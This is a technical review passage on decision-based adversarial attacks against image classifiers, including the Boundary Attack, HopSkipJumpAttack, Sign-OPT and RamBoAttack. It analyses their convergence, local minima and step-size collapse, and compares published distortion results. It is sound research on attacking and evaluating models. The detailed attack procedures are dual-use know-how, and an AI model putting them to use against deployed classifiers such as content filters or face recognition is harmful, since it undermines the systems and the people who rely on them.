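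Shi and colleagues respond by multiplying both step sizes by a fixed factor below one after every successful query. Shrinking the steps is correct, but the best factor depends on N. Near the end of a run on a flat boundary, the ideal sideways step shrinks by only about 0.75/N of its length per success, or five parts in a million for a photograph. If the steps shrink much faster than that, they become too short while there is still distortion to remove.

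The original attack instead estimates its success rates from recent queries, and short runs provide few of them. *Guessing Smart* (2018) reports that with fewer than 15,000 queries these statistics were very noisy and the adjustment did more harm than good. Its method reduces both steps after repeated failures and restores them to their original size after a success or after 50 failures in a row, which happened often with the ordinary Boundary Attack. At budgets of this size the flat model gives a best δ of 0.016 or more for a 224 by 224 photograph, so returning the sideways step to 0.01 is reasonable. Restoring the source step is harder to justify, since the average room for it at that stage is only about 0.01 per cent.

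Assuming that the attack returns exactly to the boundary without using a query also overstates its speed. The real attack spends a second query after each successful sideways step, which alone reduces its speed by about a fifth. It also has to set ε before the distance to the boundary is known, so the move often either overshoots and is lost or stops short of the boundary. From a start exactly on the boundary, the best preset ε gives an average gain of about 0.083 · tan²θ/N per attempt, compared with 0.202 for an exact return. The actual loss is smaller than this suggests, because stopping short of the boundary makes the next sideways step more likely to succeed.

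These effects all slow the attack, so on a flat boundary, no choice of δ and ε lets this kind of random search reduce distortion faster than the ideal curve on average.

### Curves, corners and clipped values

Real boundaries are curved, which can change the limit as well as the pace. If the boundary bends around the original in some directions, moving along it in those directions hardly changes r. In other directions r may change quickly, which forces the attack to take short steps everywhere. The evolution strategy has the same problem, and the guaranteed rate that Morinaga and colleagues prove for it is proportional to L/U, where L and U are lower and upper bounds on the function's curvature. If r rises a hundred times as steeply in one direction along the boundary as in another, the attack could need far more queries than the flat formula predicts.

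Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the decision boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces and bends exactly where a single unit switches between the two states. The calculation can therefore be exact on one piece. When the attack crosses to the next piece, both θ and the distance to the surface change, and the curve starts again with a different d. At an outward corner, where the adversarial side narrows towards the original, fewer than half of sideways steps succeed, however short they are. This can stall the attack before it reaches the nearest adversarial input.

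Clipping affects pictures with pure black or white areas most. A pixel value of 0 can only rise, so clipping cancels about half of the random changes to black pixels. The nearest valid adversarial picture may then lie at the edge of the permitted range, where the shortest route to it no longer follows the normal to the decision boundary.

Where a rough comparison is possible, published runs reduce distortion more slowly than the ideal curve. After 20,000 queries, the ideal curve for a photograph is at 4.4 times d. With the same number of queries, Chen and colleagues measured a median distortion about 22 times the level that Brendel and colleagues eventually reached, though the two groups used different pictures.

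## Why can the attack stop before it finds the nearest misclassified input?

On a flat decision boundary, the Boundary Attack keeps approaching the minimum adversarial distance d, although ever more slowly. On a boundary with curves and corners, it can stop at a larger distortion, either because it settles in a local minimum or because its step sizes collapse. Both produce a flat distortion curve and an ε that shrinks toward zero, so the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

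### The test for a local minimum

At a point on a smooth boundary at distance r from the original, θ is the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the original. If θ is not zero, the boundary crosses the sphere of radius r around the original, and a short slide along the boundary in the right direction reduces the distance by about sin θ times the length of the slide. A local minimum therefore needs θ = 0, which means the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle.

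That condition is not enough, because the boundary may bend. Curvature, κ, measures how tightly it bends and equals one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. Put the original at height zero and the boundary point directly above it at height r. If the boundary bends towards the original with curvature κ, then a short distance s to the side it has dropped to a height of about r − κs²/2. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the original to that point is

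s² + (r − κs²/2)² ≈ r² + (1 − κr)s².

When κr is below 1, the distance grows in both directions and the point is a local minimum. When κr is above 1, the distance shrinks and the attack can continue. A flat boundary (κ = 0) always gives a local minimum at θ = 0. A boundary whose adversarial side bulges towards the original does too, because κ is then negative.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the original was (0.2, 0.2) and the nearest boundary point was (0.2, 0.59), so r was 0.39. If the boundary there followed a circle of radius 1 curving around the original, κr would be 0.39, and a boundary point 0.1 to the side would be further from the original, at 0.398. With a circle of radius 0.3, κr would be 1.3, and a boundary point 0.1 to the side would be closer, at 0.386.

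A photograph's boundary has 150,527 independent sideways directions, and the test must hold in all of them. If κr exceeds 1 in only a few, the point is a saddle, where some moves lead closer to the original image but random moves are unlikely to find them. Exactly at a saddle, a short sideways move stays adversarial only if the average of κr, weighted by the square of the move's component in each direction, exceeds 1. A random move is spread almost evenly over all the directions, so the few with high curvature hardly affect that average. However, a real run seldom lands exactly on a saddle, and even a slight tilt in the boundary gives very short moves an even chance of staying adversarial, so a saddle is more likely to delay the attack than to end it.

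### What exact gradients would guarantee

An attacker with much better information could still end in a local minimum. Chen and colleagues analysed an idealised form of HopSkipJumpAttack that knows the gradient of S, the hidden score difference whose sign the label reveals. In each round it moves from the boundary into the adversarial side along the gradient, then straight back towards the original until it meets the boundary again. Their Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

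- the classifier has two classes;
- S is twice differentiable, and between any two points no further from the original than the start, its gradient changes by at most a constant times their distance;
- the gradient's length stays above some fixed positive number everywhere on the boundary;
- the step along the gradient in round t has length r · t^(−q), where r is the current distance and q lies between 1/2 and 1.

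Under these conditions the angle θ in round t satisfies

0 ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ c · t^(q−1)

for some constant c. Since q is below 1, the right-hand side goes to zero and θ goes with it. The guaranteed pace is slow. With q = 0.6, for example, the bound needs about 316 times as many rounds to become ten times smaller.

The theorem guarantees only that the run approaches a stationary point, where θ = 0. That point could be a saddle, and d could be much smaller elsewhere on the boundary. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their boundaries have kinks where S is not differentiable. The practical attack must also estimate the gradient from labels, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't account for.

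### A boundary with a trap

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, showed how this plays out on an artificial classifier with two input values, z₁ and z₂. Its decision boundary is the curve

z₂ = (z₁ − 2)(z₁ − 1)²(z₁ + 1)³.

Points above the curve belong to the target class and points below it to the original's class. The curve has two dips, with lowest points near (0.10, −2.05) and (1.74, −2.93), and a hump between them at (1, 0).

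An original placed at (1, −4) illustrates the effect. The closest boundary point in the left dip is 2.14 away and the closest in the right dip is 1.30 away, so d is 1.30. An attack moving from the left dip to the right one would have to pass over the hump, which is 4 away from the original. Once the Boundary Attack has settled in the left dip, it can leave only with a jump long enough to clear the hump.

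Vo and colleagues ran three attacks 100,000 times each on their classifier, always from the same starting point but with different random numbers. The Boundary Attack never found the nearest adversarial point, and neither did Sign-OPT, which uses labels to estimate in which direction the boundary is closer. HopSkipJumpAttack found it in 2.5 per cent of runs.

These percentages describe one arrangement of curve, original and starting point. The paper reports that a different starting point can lead all three attacks to the global minimum. Traps are also unusually hard to escape in two dimensions, because a hump in the curve blocks the way completely, whereas an attack on a photograph might go around it through one of the other 150,526 dimensions. The experiment shows that a trap can hold an attack almost every time, but finding out how common such traps are requires tests on real networks.

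### Hard cases on a real network

For that test, Vo and colleagues attacked a small network with four convolutional layers, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They tried to make the network misclassify each of the 10,000 test images as each of the nine other classes, or 90,000 targeted attacks per method, with 50,000 queries per attack. They call a pair of original and starting images a "hard case" if the distortion is still too high when the queries run out. In most of their comparisons, too high meant an L2 distortion above 0.9.

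Hard cases were more common for some pairs of classes than for others. In one hard case, the attacker tried to make the network label a picture of a car as a dog. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack both stopped reducing the distortion, and raising the budget to 100,000 queries did not help. The published curves for this example do not include the Boundary Attack.

The choice of starting image also mattered. With the same car and target class, the Boundary Attack did better from one photograph of a dog, and the other two attacks did better from another. Vo and colleagues then took 100 hard pairs for each group of attacks and replaced the starting image with ten others. The final distortions varied widely, while on easy pairs the attacks gave similar results. This is good evidence that some runs end too early, because d is fixed for a given original and target class. If two starting images lead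 to different final distortions, at least one of the runs has ended above d.

Attacks that alter the whole picture at once also tend to leave traces of where they began. In the adversarial images of all three methods, Vo and colleagues could still see the main edges of the starting image laid over the original. Their own attack, RamBoAttack, tries to remove such remnants piece by piece. It begins with HopSkipJumpAttack or Sign-OPT and waits until the distortion has almost stopped falling. Then it switches to a search over small square blocks:

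1. It picks a block at random in one colour channel and shifts every value in it towards the original's value by a set amount.
2. It queries the model only if the new picture is closer to the original than the current one.
3. It keeps the new picture if the label is still the target class.
4. After a pass over all positions, it reduces the amount and starts again.

On CIFAR-10, the first amount equals the largest difference in any single value between the current picture and the original. The early moves are therefore long but affect only a few values. When this search also stops making progress, Sign-OPT refines the result.

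For distortion limits between 0.9 and 1.1, RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many hard cases as Sign-OPT or HopSkipJumpAttack. It left about a fifth as many at a limit of 0.8 and about half as many at 0.7. On the artificial classifier, it found the nearest point, or came close to it, in all 100,000 runs. In every hard case it resolved, the earlier attack had stopped even though an adversarial image existed closer to the original.

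### How many hard cases are local minima?

A hard case may be due to the attack running out of queries rather than reaching a local minimum. A smaller CIFAR-10 test by Vo and colleagues, with 900 targeted attacks spread evenly over the classes, shows which attacks were still reducing distortion.

| Attack | Median distortion, 25,000 queries | Median, 50,000 queries | Mean, 25,000 queries | Mean, 50,000 queries | Standard deviation, 50,000 queries |
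|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.499 | 0.319 | 0.674 | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.296 | 0.273 | 0.507 | 0.460 | 0.683 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.286 | 0.267 | 0.526 | 0.420 | 0.562 |
| RamBoAttack, begun with HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.283 | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.300 | 0.178 |

The Boundary Attack's median fell by 36 per cent between 25,000 and 50,000 queries. On a flat boundary with ideal step sizes, the attack would come within 2 per cent of d after 25,000 queries for a picture with 3,072 values, so the real runs were much slower and many were clearly unfinished. Some of the attack's hard cases must therefore be slow runs that more queries would have improved.

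HopSkipJumpAttack's median fell by only 8 per cent over the same stretch and was already close to RamBoAttack's. Its mean was far higher, which suggests that a minority of runs got stuck at large distortions while the typical run did well. The block search mainly helped that minority. Vo and colleagues also report means because a median does not show such cases.

After 50,000 queries, the Boundary Attack had the highest median distortion in the table but a lower mean than HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT, apparently because its worst results were less bad. Random moves may be less likely to get stuck than moves that follow a single estimated direction, though comparing averages can't establish that.

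Even the stuck runs may not have reached true local minima. Vo and colleagues also suggest that, close to a minimum or on a plateau, the estimated gradient becomes so noisy that it sends the attack in the wrong direction. They did not measure θ or the curvature where the runs stopped, and the success of the block search doesn't show which explanation is right. Its long moves could have escaped a real local minimum, or they could have found a path to lower distortion that the noisy estimate had missed.

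The Boundary Attack's ImageNet results are even weaker evidence about local minima, because the attack was still far from its limit. Its median targeted distortion fell from 32.9 after 25,000 queries to 20.7 after 50,000. Vo and colleagues did not build a set of hard ImageNet cases for it, because it could not reach low distortions efficiently on that dataset.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

The ten 2017 runs on one picture, mentioned earlier, suggest that local minima are a much less serious problem. The runs reached two different minima, but the worse one had only slightly more distortion, and Brendel and colleagues describe the attack as "very stable against the choice of the initial point".

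Those runs were untargeted and used a single picture, whereas the hard cases come from targeted attacks on thousands of pictures. Much of the difference may be due to targeting. On ImageNet, an untargeted run that finds no good route to the original through one wrong class can move into any of 998 others, while a targeted run must stay inside its target class. Chen and colleagues also suspected that starting a targeted attack from an arbitrary picture of the target class might trap it in a bad local minimum.

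Other results mostly fit this explanation. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 tests of Vo and colleagues, RamBoAttack did no better than Sign-OPT or HopSkipJumpAttack. It reduced distortion to 0.5 or less for about 97 per cent of images within 25,000 queries, so few hard cases remained for its block search. On ImageNet, however, it beat HopSkipJumpAttack even in untargeted tests.

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with the gradient-based Carlini and Wagner attack, both with and without a target class. After conversion from mean squared error to L2 distance, the Boundary Attack's median on the VGG-19 network was 29 per cent lower than the Carlini and Wagner attack's without a target but 32 per cent higher with one. On CIFAR-10 it was 14 per cent lower without a target and 5 per cent higher with one. On handwritten digits, however, it was 28 per cent higher without a target and only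 16 per cent higher with one. Targeted runs also have further to go, so incomplete convergence could account for part of the change.

No experiment here varies only the goal. The ten runs and the hard cases also differ in the network, the number of queries and the kind of starting image, so the targeted goal is a likely but unproven reason.

### How a step-size rule can stop a search

The attack can also stop because its step size collapses. If the success rate stays low no matter how short the steps get, a rule that shortens steps after failures keeps shortening them until the search effectively stops moving.

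A simple rule shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a search multiplies its step length by 1.5 after a success and divides it by 1.5^(1/4), or about 1.107, after a failure. One success then cancels four failures, so the length stays steady at a success rate of 20 per cent. If the rate is stuck at 10 per cent, the logarithm of the length changes on average by

(0.1 − 0.9/4) × ln 1.5 ≈ −0.051

per query. The step becomes a million times shorter in about 270 queries. Even if the search went on for ever, its successful steps would on average add up to less than three times the length of the first step.

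A boundary can keep the success rate low in this way if each step of the search is a single random move, which succeeds only if it gets closer to the original and stays on the adversarial side. At a point on a flat boundary, the directions that do both form a wedge with an opening angle of θ, so a very short random move succeeds with probability θ/360°, whatever the number of dimensions. The rate drops to 20 per cent at θ = 72°, where r is 3.2 times d, and to 10 per cent at θ = 36°, where r is 1.24 times d. Below 72° the rule above would start to shrink the steps even though nothing blocks the path to the nearest point. The exact threshold would differ in practice, because a small gap between the current point and the boundary raises the success rate.

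Kramer (2008), in *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces*, proved that a (1+1) evolutionary algorithm with a success-based step-size rule shrinks its steps too early near the edge of the permitted region. The proof uses a simplified model of the random moves and derives the expected change in step length at each step from the success rates near the edge and the possible changes of state. Experiments supported the model. Kramer notes that in practical problems the best solution often lies on such an edge or even at a corner, where success rates are low. In an adversarial attack, the best solution always lies on an edge, because the nearest adversarial input is on the decision boundary.

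Spettel and Beyer (2018), in *Analysis of the (1, λ)-σ-Self-Adaptation Evolution Strategy with Repair by Projection*, also treat premature convergence as proven for a (1+1) strategy that uses a variant of the one-in-five rule. They study a different strategy, which moves a forbidden candidate to the nearest permitted point instead of discarding it. A decision-based attacker doesn't know where that point is, but it can use extra queries to search along a line for the boundary.

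### When premature convergence is possible

Glasmachers gives more general conditions for the (1+1) evolution strategy. He calls a point p-improvable if the success rate stays above p for all sufficiently short steps. The run comes arbitrarily close to a closed set if the search region is bounded, the function has no plateaus, and every point outside the set is p-improvable for a p above the rule's target rate. The step length below which this holds must also not shrink to zero between neighbouring points. For a smooth function without constraints, short steps succeed almost half the time wherever the slope is not zero, so a target of 20 per cent is low enough.

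A second theorem gives a condition for failure at points where the success rate falls to zero as the steps shrink. As long as every attempt fails, the rule keeps shortening the step. If the success rates at all these step lengths have a finite sum, the strategy can stay at that point forever. If it starts there with a step so short that the remaining rates add up to less than 0.01, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of ever leaving.

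Neither theorem covers points where the success rate is positive but below the target. Glasmachers discusses the function x₁ + a|x₂|, which has a sharp ridge along the line x₂ = 0. On the ridge, a random step succeeds with probability cot⁻¹(a)/180°. For a one-in-five rule, the guarantee holds if a is below about 1.38. In simulations with large enough a, the strategy stops on the ridge even though the function keeps falling along it.

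In another of these examples, which more closely resembles an attack, the search minimises distance from the origin, but a penalty keeps it out of a ball of radius 0.5 centred at distance 1. Directly behind the ball, at distance 1.5, θ is zero and κr is 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the point is not a local minimum. The better points lie between two spheres that touch there, and this region narrows so sharply near the point of contact that short random moves almost never land in it. The evolution strategy can therefore stop there if its steps are small.

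### What separate step sizes prevent

The Boundary Attack would get past that ball because it tests its sideways move before it tries to move closer to the original. A sideways move at a constant distance of 1.5 always lands outside the smaller sphere, which leaves room for a step toward the original.

Testing the orthogonal and source steps separately also protects the attack from stopping early on a flat boundary. At any θ above zero, about half of very short orthogonal steps succeed there, so the attack can recover from a δ that is too long by shortening it. It can also shorten ε, because a short enough source step always succeeds once an orthogonal step has opened a gap to the boundary. The target success rate for δ must be clearly below 50 per cent, because the rate on a flat boundary approaches 50 per cent but never reaches it.

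This protection fails at corners. Suppose two flat faces of the adversarial side meet in a corner that points towards the original, and the sideways directions across them are perpendicular. An orthogonal step then stays adversarial only if it lands on the right side of both faces, which happens 25 per cent of the time. Each further such face halves the rate, so three faces give 12.5 per cent. Shorter steps don't help, because a corner looks the same at every scale. If the attack treats 25 per cent as much too low, it will shorten δ again and again. The one-in-five rule above can handle two faces, but with three it would shrink the step a millionfold in about 360 queries.

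Success rates fall as the attack moves along such an edge towards the original. Suppose two perpendicular faces are equally far from the original, so that the nearest adversarial input lies on the edge between them. The success rate on the edge is about 20 per cent when r is 1.41 times d, and it goes to zero as r approaches d. A rule that targets a fixed success rate may therefore cut δ too early, even if the attack has made steady progress for most of the distance.

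Targeted attacks may also stop early because of corners. A targeted attack has to keep the target class's score above every other class's, so the adversarial region forms an outward corner where the boundaries set by two of these conditions meet. An untargeted attack needs only one other class to score higher than the original. Where the regions of two such classes meet at right angles, a sideways step can land in either, and 75 per cent of short steps succeed.

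For neural networks, this kind of collapse is inferred rather than measured. The proofs of Kramer and Glasmachers concern evolution strategies on mathematical test problems, and Vo and colleagues report distortions but not step sizes. The corner calculation also assumes that the picture sits exactly on the corner. In a real run, a small gap remains between them, so very short steps can succeed and δ may recover.

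To test directly for step-size collapse, an experimenter could move a stalled image back onto the boundary and try a few hundred orthogonal steps at several fixed lengths. At a smooth local minimum, nearly all short steps fail. On a flat stretch where the attack could still make progress, the success rate approaches 50 per cent as the steps get shorter, and at a corner it levels off at a lower value. If resetting δ and ε to larger values makes the distortion fall again, the step-size rule had stopped the run too early.

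## Do more queries or a better search reach a lower distortion?

Many published comparisons stop while more queries would still lower the distortion. Later attacks usually reach a smaller distortion than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries, but this can mean either that they reach the same limit sooner or that they settle at a lower one. Distinguishing the two requires running both attacks until the distortion stops falling.

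### Measured curves of the Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on 12 photographs until it converged, and plotted distortion against model calls on an axis that extends to two million. The attack makes most of the visible change early. In their targeted example, which moves a photograph of a dalmatian towards a tiger cat, people see a cat with no trace of the dog after about 10,000 calls, while the network still classifies the image as a dalmatian. The untargeted runs on ResNet-50 took about 1.2 million calls on average to converge.

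The flat-boundary model predicts a curve of this shape. If d is about 0.12, the median that the attack eventually reached on ResNet-50, then r is about 0.73 after 10,000 queries and a typical pixel changes by half a brightness level. The average run length is also plausible, but this is a weak test because in the model a run half as long would already be within 12 per cent of d.

The model fits short runs much less well. Chen and colleagues measured medians of 36.9 after 1,000 queries, 32.0 after 5,000 and 2.7 after 20,000 for the Boundary Attack on a 50-layer ResNet. With d at 0.12, the ideal values would be about 2.3, 1.0 and 0.5. Between 1,000 and 5,000 queries the median fell by only 13 per cent, so someone who stopped at 5,000 might have mistaken 32 for the floor. Over the next 15,000 queries it fell by 92 per cent. The same delay appears on CIFAR-10, where the median fell from 2.78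 to 2.34 and then to 0.27. The noisy step-size adjustment that *Guessing Smart* reported for short runs could explain the delay.

### Learning from every label: HopSkipJumpAttack

Chen and colleagues trace part of the Boundary Attack's inefficiency to how little use it makes of rejected candidates, and their HopSkipJumpAttack uses both kinds of answer to estimate the boundary's normal. Each round has three stages:

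1. The attack repeatedly halves the line between its current picture and the original until it has a point almost exactly on the boundary. At the recommended precision, this takes about 26 queries for a photograph.
2. It makes B small random changes to that point, queries each result and combines the labels into an estimate of the normal.
3. It moves along the estimate by r/√t in round t, halving the move until the label meets the goal. The next round starts from there.

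The estimate is

v = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (ℓ_b − ℓ̄) · u_b, summed over b = 1, …, B.

Here u_b is a random direction of length one. The label ℓ_b is +1 if a short move along u_b ends on the adversarial side and −1 if it doesn't, and ℓ̄ is the average of these labels. Directions that lead to the adversarial side count positively and the others negatively, so the sum tends to point towards the adversarial side. Subtracting ℓ̄ reduces the noise when the point lies slightly off the boundary and most labels are the same.

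A short calculation shows how good the estimate is on a flat boundary. Each random direction has only a small component along the normal, but the signs make these components add up, while the components in all other directions partly cancel. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is then about

√(2B / (πN + 2B)).

For a photograph and a batch of 100 labels, the cosine between the estimated direction and the boundary's normal is 0.021. The estimate is still almost perpendicular to the normal, but its component along the normal is eight times that of a typical random direction. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, about 50 labels give a cosine of 0.1. An attacker who drew single random directions would need about 47 million of them for an even chance of getting a cosine that high.

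The batch starts at 100 queries and grows with √t, so 20,000 queries allow only about 40 rounds on a photograph. In tests on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that a step length of r/√t worked best and that a constant step length hurt performance.

### Does HopSkipJumpAttack reach a lower floor?

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the Boundary Attack and with Opt, which searches over directions. The table gives median L2 distortions for 1,000 handwritten digits on a small convolutional network, 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures on a 20-layer ResNet, and 100 ImageNet photographs on a 50-layer ResNet.

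| Data and goal | Boundary, 5,000 queries | Opt, 5,000 | HopSkipJump, 5,000 | Boundary, 20,000 | Opt, 20,000 | HopSkipJump, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, untargeted | 5.45 | 3.76 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 5.91 | 4.76 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
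| ImageNet, targeted | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

On the digits, HopSkipJumpAttack's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries. After 5,000 queries its median distortion is less than a third of the Boundary Attack's, but after 20,000 the two medians differ by about 1 per cent. The distortion they both reach is not necessarily d, since the Carlini and Wagner attack reached a lower distortion than the Boundary Attack on another digit network.

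The ImageNet results don't show whether more queries or a better search reaches a lower distortion. HopSkipJumpAttack had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries, the largest budget in this comparison. Its median of 0.84 is about seven times the 0.12 that the Boundary Attack reached on ResNet-50 in the much longer runs of 2017. The two results come from different images, but nothing here suggests that HopSkipJumpAttack would eventually reach a lower distortion than the Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10, its median after 20,000 queries is half the Boundary Attack's, and both were still falling fast between 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

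The flat model suggests that much of the lead comes from the Boundary Attack's poor performance in short runs. If each estimate led to the best possible step and locating the boundary cost nothing, HopSkipJumpAttack's distortion early in a run would be about

d · √(πN/(2q))

after q queries. That is only 20 per cent below the ideal Boundary Attack. The measured gap on untargeted ImageNet runs is 93 per cent after 5,000 queries and 69 per cent after 20,000. Curved boundaries may account for some of the difference, but a better-tuned Boundary Attack could probably close much of it.

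### Searching over directions: Opt and Sign-OPT

Opt searches for the direction v with the smallest boundary distance g(v). It compares nearby directions by measuring g for each with binary search, so each comparison takes many queries.

Sign-OPT needs only one query to learn whether a slightly different direction is better. It turns the current direction v a little, keeps the old distance g(v), and queries the model with the picture at that point. If the picture is still adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attack typically tries 200 random turns, adds them up with signs that show whether each helped, and uses the sum to adjust v. It then measures the new distance by binary search.

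Like the Boundary Attack's orthogonal step, each of these queries tests a point at the current distance from the original. But the Boundary Attack acts on each result immediately, while Sign-OPT collects 200 results before it moves.

Which attack reaches the lower distortion can change with the query budget. On untargeted ImageNet runs, Opt had a lower distortion than the Boundary Attack after 5,000 queries (13.9 against 32.0) but a higher one after 20,000 (5.3 against 2.7), so a comparison at 5,000 queries would not have identified the better attack for the longer run.

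One attack's lead over another can also depend on image size. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack had almost the same median distortion after 50,000 queries. On larger photographs, Sign-OPT did much worse in at least one recent comparison. The target was a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the median distortion was 5.57 for Sign-OPT and 1.63 for HopSkipJumpAttack. Slower convergence in high dimensions could produce that gap even if both attacks had the same distortion floor.

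### Fewer dimensions, chosen well

Drawing random directions from a smaller space saves queries if the network is especially sensitive to changes in that space. *Guessing Smart* applies this idea to the Boundary Attack. Its Biased Boundary Attack draws smooth, low-frequency noise and combines it with the gradient of a substitute network. The substitute helps only if its gradients resemble those of the target.

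Suppose the attack draws directions from a space of M dimensions, and let p be the length of the part of the normal that lies in this space, where 1 would mean all of it. The cosine of the normal estimate becomes

p · √(2B / (πM + 2B)).

A randomly chosen space again gives no improvement. But if M is a hundredth of N and p is 0.5, the cosine for a photograph and 100 labels rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Reaching a cosine of 0.10 in the full space would take about 2,400 labels.

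Searching in the small space again raises the limit, to d/p on a flat boundary, or 2d in this example. An attacker who wants both speed and a low final distortion can start in the small space and return to the full one when progress slows.

### The low-rank attack of 2026

In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) learn a suitable set of directions from another network. They compute the gradients of a DenseNet-121 on 9,000 pictures and emphasise the parts that mattered most to its decisions. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. During the attack, they draw random codes, turn them into full-size directions and pass these to an existing attack. The attacker still sees only labels from the target, but also needs a reference network and a set of auxiliary pictures.

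The theoretical argument assumes that the network is locally linear. The smallest change that moves the prediction from one class to another then points along the difference between the gradients of the two classes' scores, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, that is 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. But this space depends on the picture and on the target network's gradients, which a decision-based attacker can't see. The method therefore relies on the empirical claim that different networks and pictures share useful directions.

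The evidence for that claim is fairly strong. Against a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the plain HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median L2 distortion of 1.81. The median was about 0.6 with directions learned from ImageNet pictures, and still below 0.8 with directions learned from photographs of human faces. Having fewer dimensions was not enough on its own, because the attack performed only about as well as the plain version when the team replaced the autoencoder with 9,024 linear components of the same gradients.

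The table shows median L2 distortions for untargeted attacks on pre-trained networks, using one of the four gradient-weighting methods tested. The attacks used 100 images per network, plus another 1,000 for the vision transformer.

| Target network and data | HopSkipJump, plain / low-rank | Sign-OPT, plain / low-rank | RamBoAttack, plain / low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 / 1.07 | 5.57 / 1.71 | 1.88 / 1.10 |
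| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 / 1.40 | 5.32 / 2.46 | 2.05 / 1.32 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 2.64 / 0.82 | 3.05 / 0.55 | 2.53 / 1.04 |
| ResNet-34, cars | 2.94 / 2.51 | 3.09 / 2.23 | 2.73 / 1.79 |

On the bird pictures, the three plain attacks ended between 2.5 and 3.1, while the low-rank version of Sign-OPT reached a median of 0.55. Restricting the directions cannot bring the nearest adversarial picture any closer, so the plain attacks had ended far above the network's true limit, d, even though their results were similar. The low-rank versions also differed from one another by a factor of almost two, so the weaker ones were still above d on at least some pictures.

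It is less clear why the plain attacks ended at such high distortion. Liu and colleagues write that they gave each attack enough queries to approach convergence. They set a limit of 20,000 for RamBoAttack but report no total for the other two, so the comparison may not show the lowest distortion each attack can reach. On the bird images, the plain HopSkipJumpAttack needed about 10,000 queries to reduce the network's accuracy to 66 per cent at a distortion limit of 2, while the low-rank version needed fewer than 1,000. The network's final accuracy under the plain attack was also 66 per cent, so either the run ended near 10,000 queries or further queries did not lower it.

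Even the ideal Boundary Attack is still far above d after 20,000 queries on a photograph, so slow convergence is enough to explain most of these differences. The low-rank attack clearly reaches low distortions sooner, but it is unknown whether the plain attacks would eventually reach the same distortions.

### Searching in a plane

SurFree, the Tangent Attack and CGBA restrict each search to a plane. The original, the current boundary point and one further direction define this plane, and the attack looks in it for a boundary point closer to the original.

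If the boundary is flat, it crosses the plane in a straight line. The point on that line closest to the original lies on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point, because the shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle. SurFree (2021) searches along this circle in randomly chosen planes, without estimating the normal. CGBA (2023) uses an estimated normal to choose the plane, then searches along a semicircle. The semicircle ends at the original, so a search that starts on the adversarial side must cross the boundary, even if the boundary is curved. The Tangent Attack (2021) draws a small circle around the current point and searches for the boundary along a line from the original that is tangent to the circle.

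In the flat model, the best point in a random plane lowers the distortion by an average fraction of tan²θ/(2N), about two and a half times the ideal Boundary Attack's gain per query. A search that uses three or more queries per plane is therefore no better than the ideal Boundary Attack, and finding a crossing accurately usually takes more than three. SurFree's practical advantage over the Boundary Attack must then come mainly from other sources, such as favoring low-frequency directions and avoiding badly adjusted step sizes.

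A planar search is far more useful with an estimated normal. At r = 10d, an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is 0.021 lets the search reduce r to about 9.8d, while a cosine of 0.10 lets it reach about 7.1d. With a perfect estimate, one search on a flat boundary would reach d. However, most of the queries still go toward estimating the normal.

None of this lowers the minimum distortion the attack can reach on a flat boundary. On a curved boundary, a long move within a plane might get past a local minimum where short steps would get stuck. This is worth testing with long runs from several starting points.

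### Does the search have to stay on the boundary?

The Triangle Attack, published in 2022, starts from the observation that the original, the current adversarial picture and the next candidate form a triangle. Let α be the angle at the original and γ the angle at the current picture. By the law of sines, the candidate's distance from the original is

r · sin γ / sin(α + γ).

This is smaller than r whenever α + 2γ is less than 180°. The attacker can therefore choose a candidate that is certain to be closer and use a query only to check its label. By this argument, the attack doesn't need to find the boundary or stay on it. It picks its planes from low-frequency directions and adjusts the angle after successes and failures.

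The argument holds for searches that test one candidate at a time. At r = 2d, the best point in a random plane of the full picture space lowers r by about one part in 100,000. Halving a line ten times locates the boundary only to a thousandth of the line's length, which is too coarse to detect that gain. Reaching the necessary precision would take about 17 queries, which are better used to test new candidates. The Boundary Attack already works this way, since it never locates the boundary exactly.

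The argument fails for attacks that estimate the normal from labels. HopSkipJumpAttack can estimate the normal from a batch of small test moves only if some of them cross the boundary. For a photograph, a random move of length β typically changes the distance from the boundary by only β/388. If the current point is 3β/388 inside the adversarial side, only about one move in 740 crosses back. All the labels in a batch of 100 would then be the same in 87 per cent of cases, giving no information about the normal.

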